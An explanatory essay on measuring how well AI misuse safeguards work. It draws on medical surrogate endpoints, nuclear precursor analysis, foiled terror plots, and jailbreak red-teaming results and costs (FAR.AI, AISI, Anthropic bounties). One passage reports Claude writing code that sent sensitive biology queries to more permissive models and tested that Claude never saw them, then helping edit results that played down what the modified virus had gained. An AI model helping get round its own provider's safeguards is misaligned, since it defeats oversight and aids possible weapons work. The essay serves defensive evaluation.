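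Sampling stops working when misuse is very rare. If one conversation in ten million involves planning a biological attack, a million sampled conversations contain 0.1 such cases on average, and the sample has a 90% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, finding none would only show that the rate was probably below three per million, which is 30 times the true rate. If a safeguard then halved the true rate, the next sample would almost certainly contain none either.

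Finding about 100 cases would require reading a billion conversations, a year's work for 10,000 reviewers. AI reviewers could read that many much more cheaply, but errors would then be the main problem. A reviewer that was wrong about one harmless conversation in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 10,000, compared with about 100 real cases. People could check every flagged conversation, but they wouldn't see the cases the AI had missed.

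A company could instead concentrate on suspicious conversations. Suppose a filter picks out 1% of all conversations, and this 1% contains 90% of the real cases. A random million from that group would contain about nine cases instead of 0.1. But to confirm the 90% figure, the company would have to search the other 99% of conversations for the cases the filter missed, which are also the ones where the attackers were best at seeming harmless.

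Surveys work in a similar way for harms that victims notice. If researchers ask 10,000 randomly chosen adults whether a scammer has cheated them in the past year, and 1% say yes, they have about 100 cases. Those cases include victims who never told the police. But many victims won't know whether the voice on the phone was cloned, and hardly any will know which company's software produced it.

To learn whether a safeguard caused a fall in incidents, the company also needs a control group. Since November 2026, ChatGPT has interrupted some searches for child abuse material with a warning, deleted the conversation and paused the account for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America. If OpenAI's reports fall in 2027, the warnings may have deterred people, sent them elsewhere, or just stopped the same people from trying repeatedly. OpenAI could have learned more by introducing the warnings for a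 random half of its users first, while still blocking and reporting abuse by everyone.

Suppose each half made 1,000 attempts in the month before the change. In the month after, the half with warnings makes 600 and the half without them makes 1,200. Without warnings, the first half would probably have made 1,200 as well, so the real reduction is 50%. Comparing the first half only with its own previous month would give a reduction of 40%, because that leaves out the 20% rise seen in the other half.

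Displacement could produce the same numbers. Perhaps there was no general rise, and the warnings cut attempts in the first group by 400, but 200 of those moved to new accounts that happened to be in the control group. Total attempts would then have fallen from 2,000 to 1,800, or only 10%. OpenAI could check for this by varying the share of accounts that get warnings. If people are moving between accounts, attempts per account in the control group should rise more when 90% of accounts get warnings than when 10% do.

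This design can't account for people who switch to another company's model, and it would be a bad way to test safeguards against mass-casualty weapons. No responsible developer would turn off its biological filters for half its users, and if there were no attacks in either group, the developer would learn nothing about how many attacks the filters prevent.

### From common misuse to catastrophe

Safeguards that measurably reduce fraud may not work against biological attacks, because a safeguard can greatly reduce common misuse just by stopping the least determined people. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, of whom 990 give up after one refusal and ten keep trying for weeks. A filter that stops only the 990 reduces misuse by 99%, but anyone planning a catastrophe is probably among the other ten.

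The safeguards also differ. Hash matching works well against child abuse images because offenders share the same files repeatedly. NCMEC found that only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos companies reported in 2025 were unique. Someone asking for help with a new weapon doesn't need to send anything a company has seen before. A company also gets feedback on common misuse every day, so it can learn which filters work and improve them, but it may never discover that a filter against biological weapons has failed.

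Airport screening also shows a limit of counting incidents. Its introduction coincided with a steep fall in the ordinary hijackings of the early 1970s, but on 11 September 2001 nineteen men passed through airport checkpoints and seized four airliners. They probably carried knives with blades short enough to be allowed on board. Nobody could have predicted this attack from the number of earlier hijackings, because these hijackers wanted to crash the planes rather than land them somewhere.

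Some parts of a company's defences protect against both common and catastrophic misuse. Scammers and would-be terrorists both need accounts, and both may use published jailbreaks or come back after a ban. Failure against common misuse is more informative than success. If a company can't stop banned scammers from opening new accounts, it probably can't stop a banned terrorist either. Stopping scammers shows only that it can keep out people who mostly want easy money and can try a different service.

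## Counting attempts and near misses

Fraud is easy to count, but a developer can learn little from it about catastrophic misuse. Attempts to cause a catastrophe are closer to what the strictest safeguards are meant to prevent. If a group starts work on a biological weapon and gives up before anyone dies, investigators can still learn who the group was, how far it got and why it stopped. An event like this, which could have led to the target event but stopped short of it, is called a precursor. Precursors should be more common than catastrophes, because most attempts at something difficult fail.

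Counting precursors helps only if fewer of them means less danger. Doctors once assumed that patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were in less danger, and patients died because of it.

### What medicine learned about substitute measures

Researchers testing whether a drug saves lives may have to wait years for enough deaths to compare. They often use a surrogate endpoint instead, something that can be measured sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack looked like a good surrogate endpoint. Patients who had them were more likely to die suddenly, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives.

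The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators first checked that a drug could suppress a patient's irregular beats, then randomly gave the patient that drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs had improved the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

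Nonfatal events in the trial, such as fainting and dangerous but survivable heart rhythms, were about equally common in both groups. A researcher who counted only these near misses would have concluded that the drugs were harmless.

Other surrogates have failed in the same way. *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* gives the example of fluoride for osteoporosis, which made patients' bones denser but led to more fractures.

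In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) sets out. The surrogate must predict the true outcome, and once a researcher knows a patient's surrogate reading, knowing the patient's treatment must not improve the prediction. In other words, the treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. Irregular heartbeats failed this test, because two patients with equally steady hearts had very different chances of dying if only one was taking the drug.

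An AI safeguard could also change the danger in ways that the developer's measure leaves out. Suppose a developer counts the people who get dangerous help from its model, and a new filter halves that number. Some of the people the filter blocks switch to open models, where nobody can notice them and call the police.

Few real surrogates meet Prentice's standard. A guideline for designing trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls his criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Statisticians now often compare many trials to see whether the treatments that improve the surrogate most also help patients most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* notes that candidate surrogates are usually linked to the outcome in individual patients but pass this test across treatments less often.

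AI developers can't compare safeguards this way because they would need many trials in which catastrophes happened. Instead, they have to argue from what they know about how an attack works. A substitute measure should at least lie on the causal path to the harm, and changing it should change the harm.

People on both sides can affect the number in security, which adds two requirements that medicine mostly avoids. The first is that the protecting body shouldn't be able to improve the measure merely by working differently or changing a definition. *Chasing Ghosts* (Mueller and Stewart, 2016), a sceptical book about American counter-terrorism, gives an extreme example from the European witch hunts. Scottish officials found and executed about fifty witches a year, while English officials found about five. The difference arose because Scottish officials used torture to get confessions and English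 officials did not.

Attackers also shouldn't be able to make the measure meaningless. If a company counts users who say they want to kill people, dangerous users can reduce the count to zero by keeping their plans to themselves.

Precursors meet the causal requirements better than arrests or bans do, because every attack has to be attempted first. Whether they also meet the other two requirements better depends on who records them and how.

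### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the most developed system for learning from near misses. In 1978 a committee reviewing the government's main study of reactor risk recommended analysing precursors to accidents as they appeared. The NRC set up a programme to do this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how the program works. Plant operators must report certain events, such as the failure of a safety system. Reviewers at a national laboratory check each report against a list of criteria and discard about 85%. NRC analysts study the rest using a computer model of the plant. The model contains the chance that each important pump, valve or generator will fail, and the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor's core.

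To score an event, the analysts set the chance of failure to 100% for everything that failed, leave everything else at its usual chance, and calculate how likely core damage would have been. This score is called the conditional core damage probability. An event usually counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

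Suppose a plant's core melts only if the plant loses grid power and both of its backup generators fail. A storm cuts off the grid and one generator breaks, but the other, which fails one time in 50, starts. The core doesn't melt, but the event still scores 1 in 50, because that was the chance that the second generator would also fail and cause a meltdown.

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 has one of the highest scores on the NRC's list. An engineer using a candle to check for air leaks around a wall seal set fire to the electrical cables. One reactor lost all of its emergency core cooling systems. Operators shut it down by hand and cooled it with pumps intended for other purposes. The core was not damaged, so a count of core-damage accidents would leave out the fire, but the NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage at 0.4.

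The analysts use a related calculation for faults they find before an accident begins. If a generator was broken for three months but was never needed, they estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage during that time.

The scores matter much more than the number of precursors. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists ten precursors for 2024. In one, a reactor in Texas lost its outside power and shut down automatically, and the backup equipment started. That event scored four in a million, about 100,000 times lower than the Browns Ferry fire. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 made up about 65% of the total risk.

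The scores concern the path to core damage, but they depend partly on the NRC's methods. For example, analysts have included earthquake risk for all faulty equipment only since 2018, so a broken pump could score higher now than it would have in 2017. The NRC doesn't redo finished analyses, which makes old and new scores harder to compare.

The NRC also takes the lack of any upward trend over the decade as a sign that its oversight and the operators' own efforts are effective, which is a stronger conclusion than the figures can support. With only about seven precursors a year, a moderate increase would be hard to detect, and the number could have stayed flat for other reasons.

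The method does not account for attackers, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to copy it. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of the programme. A generator's failure rate also comes from experience with many similar generators, and nobody timed their failures to do the most harm.

### Failed and foiled terrorist plots

Terrorism researchers study people who want the worst outcome. In the Brookings book *Countering Terrorism*, Martha Crenshaw and Gary LaFree argue that completed attacks give an incomplete picture because most attempts fail or are foiled by the authorities. They want researchers to ask who planned what, how close the plotters came and what they intended.

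On Christmas Day 2009, for example, a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner carrying 290 people with explosives hidden in his underwear, but he failed to detonate them properly. The plot was the first by al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula against a target in the United States, and the group tried again the next year by sending parcels filled with explosives. Someone who counted only successful attacks would have missed both the group's ambition and how close it had come to succeeding.

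*Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017) covers 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. They recorded separately whether each plot was completed, successful, failed or foiled. A plot could have more than one of these outcomes, since police might stop one part while another goes ahead. Their interim results, in *Jihadist Plots in the United States* (2017), cover 109 plots up to February 2016. Only 13 were both completed and successful. The authorities or others had completely foiled 72% and partly foiled another 9%.

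Judging safeguards requires distinguishing plots that were foiled from plots that failed on their own. The Christmas bomb got through airport security and onto the plane, but it was faulty. Counting the flight's safe landing as a success for the screeners would therefore be a mistake.

Researchers disagree about how many of these plots were serious. *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treats each foiled plot as a success and gives most of the credit to information sharing and intelligence gathering under the Bush administration. Heritage had counted at least 19 foiled plots when it began counting in 2007, and at least 50 by 2012. Its *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11*, published after the Boston Marathon bombing, started to include successful attacks, so its total isn't a count of foiled plots. *The Origins of America's Jihadists* (Jenkins,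 2017) counted 86 plots and 22 attacks since September 2001.

Mueller and Stewart list 62 cases involving about 100 people, close to Heritage's total, but they interpret them very differently. They think most of the leads the authorities considered worth pursuing led to schemes that were "either trivial or at most aspirational". In their account, the police overestimate the competence of hotheads who imagine they can change the world by blowing something up.

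Both sides could be right about the same list of foiled plots. Suppose the police foil 60 plots, of which 58 had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and two had a 1 in 2 chance. Nearly all of the plots were hopeless, but foiling them still prevented about one attack on average, almost entirely because the police stopped the two dangerous ones.

The NRC's method would settle the argument if anyone could calculate those chances, but nobody can model a terrorist cell as well as the NRC models a power plant. Rough judgments may still be enough for extreme cases. Experts might disagree about whether the Christmas bomb had a 30% or a 90% chance of working, but none of them would say one in a million. Less extreme plots are harder to judge, particularly when an undercover officer supplied the bomb, because the analyst then has to guess what the suspect would have managed alone.

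### Five biology cases at Anthropic

AI companies have recently begun to publish something similar to a list of plots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In five of the cases, researchers used Claude for biology that could contribute to a weapon. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind about its own platform.

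| Work on Claude | How far it got | Models named for the case | What the filter did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus more harmful | Research went beyond the proposal | None | Blocked the application |
| Planning research on bird flu that has adapted to mammals | Early planning, probably with access to virus samples | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
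| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Complete draft in about an hour | Opus 5 | Let it through |
| Atlas of venom toxins, and software to design new ones | Design software | None | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computer designs and progress reports | None | Mostly let it through |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. The only misuse it found of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, was one case of a competitor copying a model's abilities. Stronger safeguards on those models may partly explain why it found so little, but five biology cases are too few to show that they do.

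Nobody outside the laboratories knows whether any of these projects was a near miss. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't claim they intended harm. The same research could lead to vaccines, painkillers or weapons. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya project: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised". But Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Their disagreement resembles Heritage's with Mueller and Stewart, except that here even the purpose of the work is in doubt.

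Asking scientists about their work might not reveal whether they are helping to build a weapon, because they may not know. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

The five cases also can't show how common such work is, because Anthropic chose them for being the most notable and novel. A report with ten cases next year wouldn't mean that the danger had doubled. Anthropic's search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states is a better basis for comparison. It found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. If Anthropic repeated the search every few months with the same method and published the results, readers could begin to see a trend, though the search would still miss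 scientists who had hidden where they worked.

The chikungunya case shows how attackers can undermine a count. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, and its operator was back within days. The operator then set the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if any of those questions reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

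After the change, Anthropic's filter would have had fewer dangerous requests from the platform to block, so someone counting blocked requests would have seen an improvement. Meanwhile, the research continued, and Claude helped edit its written results, which now emphasised the functions the modified virus had lost over those it had gained.

Anthropic built the filter mainly to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but all five cases involved trained researchers, most of them with links to a state institution or programme. The cases are reasonable evidence that state-supported scientists want to use Claude and can get around its access checks. They provide very little evidence about whether a lone amateur could get past the filter, and a developer that reported one total for both groups would hide the difference.

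### What to record about each attempt

A useful record of precursors includes at least what each person intended, what they were capable of, how far they got and what stopped them. Combining these into one number too early loses most of their value. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, for example, gave each user a single risk score.

An angry teenager who asks for a nerve agent recipe but has no chemistry training might get nine out of ten from a reviewer for intent and one for capability. A virologist with a high-security laboratory and an unclear purpose might get one for intent and nine for capability. Both have a total of ten, but a company would want to respond to them differently, because the teenager needs years of training to become dangerous, whereas the virologist only needs a different motive or employer.

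Cyberattackers can also gain the ability to cause damage without intending to use it. Anthropic's report describes data thieves who broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control the current in electric-car chargers in customers' homes. They were extortionists, so they may never have wanted to damage anything. But if their claim was true, their access would have been useful to someone who did.

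Reviewers need to be able to mark intent as unknown. In the bird flu case, a reviewer could record unknown intent, high capability and an early stage, and add that the filter had limited the help to weak models before Anthropic banned the account. A reviewer forced to choose between "malicious" and "legitimate" would be recording a guess as if it were data.

How far someone has progressed should be judged by their actions as well as their prompts. A person who has asked 500 questions about a pathogen may be no closer to a weapon than one who has asked five. Ordering equipment, obtaining a sample or producing a small amount of a toxin would be real progress. An AI company can rarely see these steps, so the most useful records would combine its logs with information from police and suppliers.

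The most important thing to record about an attempt, for judging safeguards, is what stopped it. Suppose investigators know of ten serious attempts to get help with a weapon from one company's model last year and ten this year. Last year the filter stopped eight, and police caught the other two after the model had helped. This year the filter stopped only three, and police caught the other seven after the model had helped. The total hasn't changed, but the filter's success rate has fallen from 80% to 30%.

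The comparison has two weaknesses. With so few cases, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The success rate is also too high if the police missed some attackers who got help. If they missed two last year, the filter stopped 8 of 12 attempts, or 67%. Even so, the rate is more informative than the total.

Different reviewers should also reach similar scores. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, distinguishes validity (whether a measure reflects what it is supposed to measure) from reliability (whether it gives consistent results). A company could check reliability by having two people score each case separately. It could improve validity by giving the cases to outside experts who don't know which safeguard was involved, since its own staff have an interest in rating the cases they stopped as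 serious and the ones they missed as trivial. Whenever the scoring rules change, the company should have old cases rescored, because the new rules alone could create an apparent trend.

### Whether near misses resemble catastrophes

Near misses, like everyday scams, may have different causes from catastrophes. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the heart-rhythm drugs it tested more than doubled deaths but left the rate of nonfatal events unchanged.

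The best evidence that near misses can help prevent accidents comes from nuclear power. In September 1977, a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators brought the reactor under control, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that the event had a one in a thousand chance of leading to core damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there misunderstood what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Engineers might have prevented this accident by studying the Davis-Besse event closely.

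The valve was a good precursor because it was a step toward a meltdown, regardless of how much damage it did in 1977. A worker who falls and breaks a leg at a nuclear plant suffers more harm than anyone did at Davis-Besse that day, but the NRC would not count the fall as a precursor. By the same reasoning, a failed attempt to grow a dangerous pathogen in a garage is a precursor even if nobody is hurt.

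Terrorist plots are a less certain case. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016) notes that few researchers had directly compared the features of successful and unsuccessful jihadist plots in the United States. One reason to expect differences is that a large conspiracy needs more people, messages and time, which gives the police more chances to discover it. The attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015 were a married couple, and investigators found no sign that they had been in direct contact with Islamic State. If small plots like theirs tend to succeed more often, large conspiracies will be overrepresented in a collection of foiled plots.

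AI companies' records probably have a similar bias, since careless attackers are easier to catch. More careful attackers may fail for different reasons, or succeed.

Analysts also can't recognise a precursor without some idea of the catastrophe it could lead to. Before September 2001, few thought small terrorist groups seriously threatened American national security, so most had little reason to connect a strange interest in flying lessons with mass murder. The NRC partly protects against this problem by telling reviewers to keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage, even if it meets no other criterion. AI companies could do the same for attempts that don't fit their existing lists of threats. But a group that uses an open model might leave no trace in any company's records, and investigators could first hear of it after an attack.

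## Testing safeguards with planted cases and hired attackers

To count near misses, a developer has to wait for attackers and then notice them. It can also stage attacks itself, for example by hiring someone to ask its model for help with a nerve agent. The filter has to handle that request just as it would a real one. The developer can stage a thousand such requests in a week, while real ones may arrive only a few times a year.

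A developer that plants 200 dangerous requests and blocks 180 of them knows that its recall on those requests is 90% because, unlike police looking for plotters, it has a complete list of what there was to find.

Planted cases and hired attackers can test safeguards only against the early steps of an attack. A tester can try to get instructions for a weapon out of a model but can't carry out an attack with them. The tests therefore measure whether a safeguard blocks help, but not whether blocking it prevents attacks.

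### Covert tests of airports and DNA companies

Governments test airport screening this way. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners' recall was 3 in 70, or about 4%. Even allowing for chance in a test this small, their true recall for items like these was probably between 1% and 12%.

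At the time, no terrorist had brought down an American airliner since September 2001. The test suggests that this record, which made the checkpoints look effective, was mostly due to other things, such as intelligence work or a shortage of people trying. The checkpoints may also have deterred attackers who didn't know how much the screeners missed, but a test of recall can't measure deterrence.

Screeners who know a test is coming will presumably look harder, so the investigators kept their tests secret. An AI company would also need to keep tests of its human reviewers secret. It could pay actors to reveal a violent plan over several weeks of conversation, then record whether reviewers passed the case on.

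Companies that make DNA to order have a problem similar to that of AI developers. Most of their customers are ordinary researchers, but a few might want part of a dangerous virus, so many companies screen their orders. In a test published in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies with the FBI's approval, and 36 of the companies shipped them.

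This measures the industry better than it measures any one company. A company that shipped a test order might catch no such orders, or it might catch 90% of them and have been unlucky. To tell the difference, testers would have to send the same company dozens of orders.

An attacker, though, can try the whole industry and needs only one careless supplier. Even if each of the 38 companies improved enough to catch 95% of dangerous orders, someone who tried them all would have an 86% chance of finding at least one that shipped, assuming their mistakes were independent.

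### Estimating recall from planted cases

A filter that catches every planted case may still miss some real ones. By the rule of three, a filter that misses nothing in 300 planted cases probably has a miss rate below about 1%.

That limit applies only to cases like the 300. If they consist of 30 examples each of ten kinds of request, the test shows only that the miss rate for any one kind is probably below 10%. The 10% limit matters more, because attackers can look for the kind that the filter handles worst. Lowering it to 1% for all ten kinds would take 3,000 cases.

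Measured recall also depends on the mix of planted cases. If 270 of the 300 are crude requests and 30 are skilful, a filter that catches all the crude ones and half the skilful ones has a recall of 95% overall, but only 50% against skilful attackers, who matter most.

The AI Security Institute notes that testing all of a company's safeguards together is often impractical, and suggests testing parts separately and combining the results. Combining results needs care because safeguards may miss the same cases. If a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of planted cases, the two together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same cases.

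Testers should plant harmless cases too, because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score on harmful cases alone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested two of OpenAI's models with both kinds of request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The share of harmful requests that got through fell by about half, but mistaken refusals became nearly five times as common.

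SecureBio counted an answer as a refusal if it avoided the substance of the question. The way answers are classified can affect the result as much as the filter does, especially when the classification is automated. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI used software to classify each attack as a success or failure, then compared the software's classifications with people's judgments of 600 responses. The software missed 23.6% of the successful attacks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed ones as successes.

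The second error is the more serious one for a strong safeguard. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed. Software with these error rates would find about 8 of them and wrongly count about 23 failed attacks as successes, so the safeguard would appear to fail about three times as often as it does. People should therefore check every apparent success, which is feasible when there are only about 30.

### Why the percentage of attacks blocked can mislead

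OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was larger for high-risk biology, where the system card gives 97.3% for Astra and 5.8% for Sol.

A model's refusal rate can depend heavily on how the test requests were made. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of dangerous biology requests that OpenAI had generated using attacker models instructed to get past GPT models. OpenAI expected earlier models to do badly on these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of SecureBio's requests. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried 1,500 different jailbreaks on it and found no universal one.

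These results can both be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI switched off its production filters to test the model alone, while FAR.AI tested the model as paying customers use it, and each group wrote its own attacks. A refusal rate depends on the prompts as much as on the safeguard, so two developers' rates are comparable only if they used the same prompts with the same safeguards running.

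Attackers can also try more than once. A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of blocking all of 100 independent attempts. OpenAI accounts for this in another test, where automated attackers adjust their approach during the conversation. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts, and OpenAI reports how the pass rate changes as that number increases.

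Universal jailbreaks make the percentage of attacks blocked even less useful. Suppose a safeguard stops 999 of the 1,000 jailbreaks that testers try. It has blocked 99.9% of them, but if the last one works on every request, the safeguard won't stop anyone who has it.

For this reason, many testers measure how much time or money it takes to find an attack that works. Unlike a percentage, this figure measures something that real attackers also have to spend.

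### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by having its own experts attack models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that got the first model to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting the second model to answer such requests took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

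If each figure comes from a single search, luck could explain part of the difference. If the time it takes to find a jailbreak varies like the waiting time between events in the Poisson model, two equally strong models would differ this much, in this direction, only about 2% of the time. The second model was therefore very probably harder to break, but it is less clear how much harder, because one search of seven hours is compatible with an average search time of two hours or of 280 hours.

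Biological misuse, which AISI chose for this comparison, is one of the areas that developers defend best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports five hours of effort for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

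More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes the improvement mostly to developers' work on their safeguards, which would explain why the improvement was so uneven.

To measure how much effort a jailbreak takes, Anthropic invited outsiders in 2024 to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that later became part of its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded.

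The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more permissive version, which blocked more than 95% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. In February 2025, Anthropic opened this version to the public for a week. About 340 people spent roughly 3,700 hours attacking it. Four of them got through all eight stages of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

The two tests don't show that the filters became easier to break, even though nobody found a universal jailbreak in the first and someone found one within days in the second. Going 3,000 hours without a success only rules out rates above about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, and one success in 3,700 hours is well below that rate. Both results are consistent with a safeguard that yields one universal jailbreak every several thousand hours. The high percentage of blocked attempts did not indicate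 whether such a jailbreak existed.

Anthropic deployed filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort are a less useful measure once a program can search for jailbreaks, so testers also need to record computing costs.

### What a universal jailbreak costs

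FAR.AI reports its leaderboard results in dollars. In summer 2026, its researchers assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on a few harmful requests and dropped the combinations that did badly. They tested the rest on 72 requests in each field and counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of them.

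FAR.AI used the random search to estimate how much it would cost an attacker to find one universal jailbreak. In this estimate, many slight variations on one trick count as little more than one discovery.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
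| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The random search found no universal jailbreak in the twelve cells marked "over $14,200", so FAR.AI used the rule of three to calculate a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that works is probably below 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing combinations at random would then need to try more than 333 on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost at least $14,200.

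The bound depends on how long FAR.AI searched, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also doesn't rule out a successful attack by a novice with $30,000, the attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. To rule that out, FAR.AI would have had to try a little more than twice as many combinations and still find nothing.

The prices below $1,000 are also rough. They cover what the AI company charges for using the model but not the attacker's labour, and they assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software and drops unpromising combinations early. If the attacker instead tested every combination thoroughly, a chemical jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost about $3,300 rather than $307. FAR.AI varied several assumptions like this one, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

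Experience makes a large difference. Of the 500 combinations that the human tester chose, 385 were universal in at least one field against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random search had found 63 and 18, respectively, in twice as many attempts. Neither the tester nor the random search found anything against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attacker who can choose among the four models will pay the lowest price in each column. For chemical weapons this is $102, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their own safeguards. All four models did well in biology, but FAR.AI didn't include any open-weight models, whose users can cheaply remove the safeguards.

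A developer can also fix safeguards in one field without improving the others. Ten of the human tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the old one, or more.

FAR.AI turned its tests into a Minimal Standard, which requires that a model not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily found jailbreak from a defined set. Other developers have already published and deployed defences against these attacks, so a model that fails is demonstrably behind the best current practice. Passing proves much less, because the standard excludes whole classes of attack, including those that adapt to the model's responses. It also doesn't cover the automated technique that AISI announced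 in February.

### Hired testers and real attackers

A test in which nobody breaks a safeguard is reassuring only if the testers were at least as capable as the attackers the safeguard has to stop. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) think that testers can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialists and a large budget. It is hard to check whether testers could match a state, because what states can do is classified.

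OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much the results depend on who does the testing. Four private companies attacked the model's safeguards, with more information than an ordinary user gets about what the filters were blocking. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and it added countermeasures. OpenAI's testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which the outside companies couldn't.

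If OpenAI had relied only on the outside companies, it could truthfully have reported that four expert teams found nothing. One part of its internal search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the model under attack. OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks the search found, so outsiders can't calculate how much computing each one took.

Testers may also overestimate how easy an attack is. They have permission, so they don't have to worry about the police, and the developer may leave their accounts open. FAR.AI's method starts by trying each combination on eight requests per field, so trying 333 combinations takes at least 2,664 requests. If a company closed an account after every 100 suspicious requests, a real attacker would need 27 accounts. FAR.AI's prices don't include the cost of replacing closed accounts.

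Attackers can share what they find. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to discover, and 5,000 hobbyists each spend an hour a week looking. Together they would find about five a week, and if one of them published a jailbreak, a would-be terrorist could use it without searching. The time needed to find a jailbreak is therefore a good measure of security only against people who work alone, or for as long as the finders keep their jailbreaks private.

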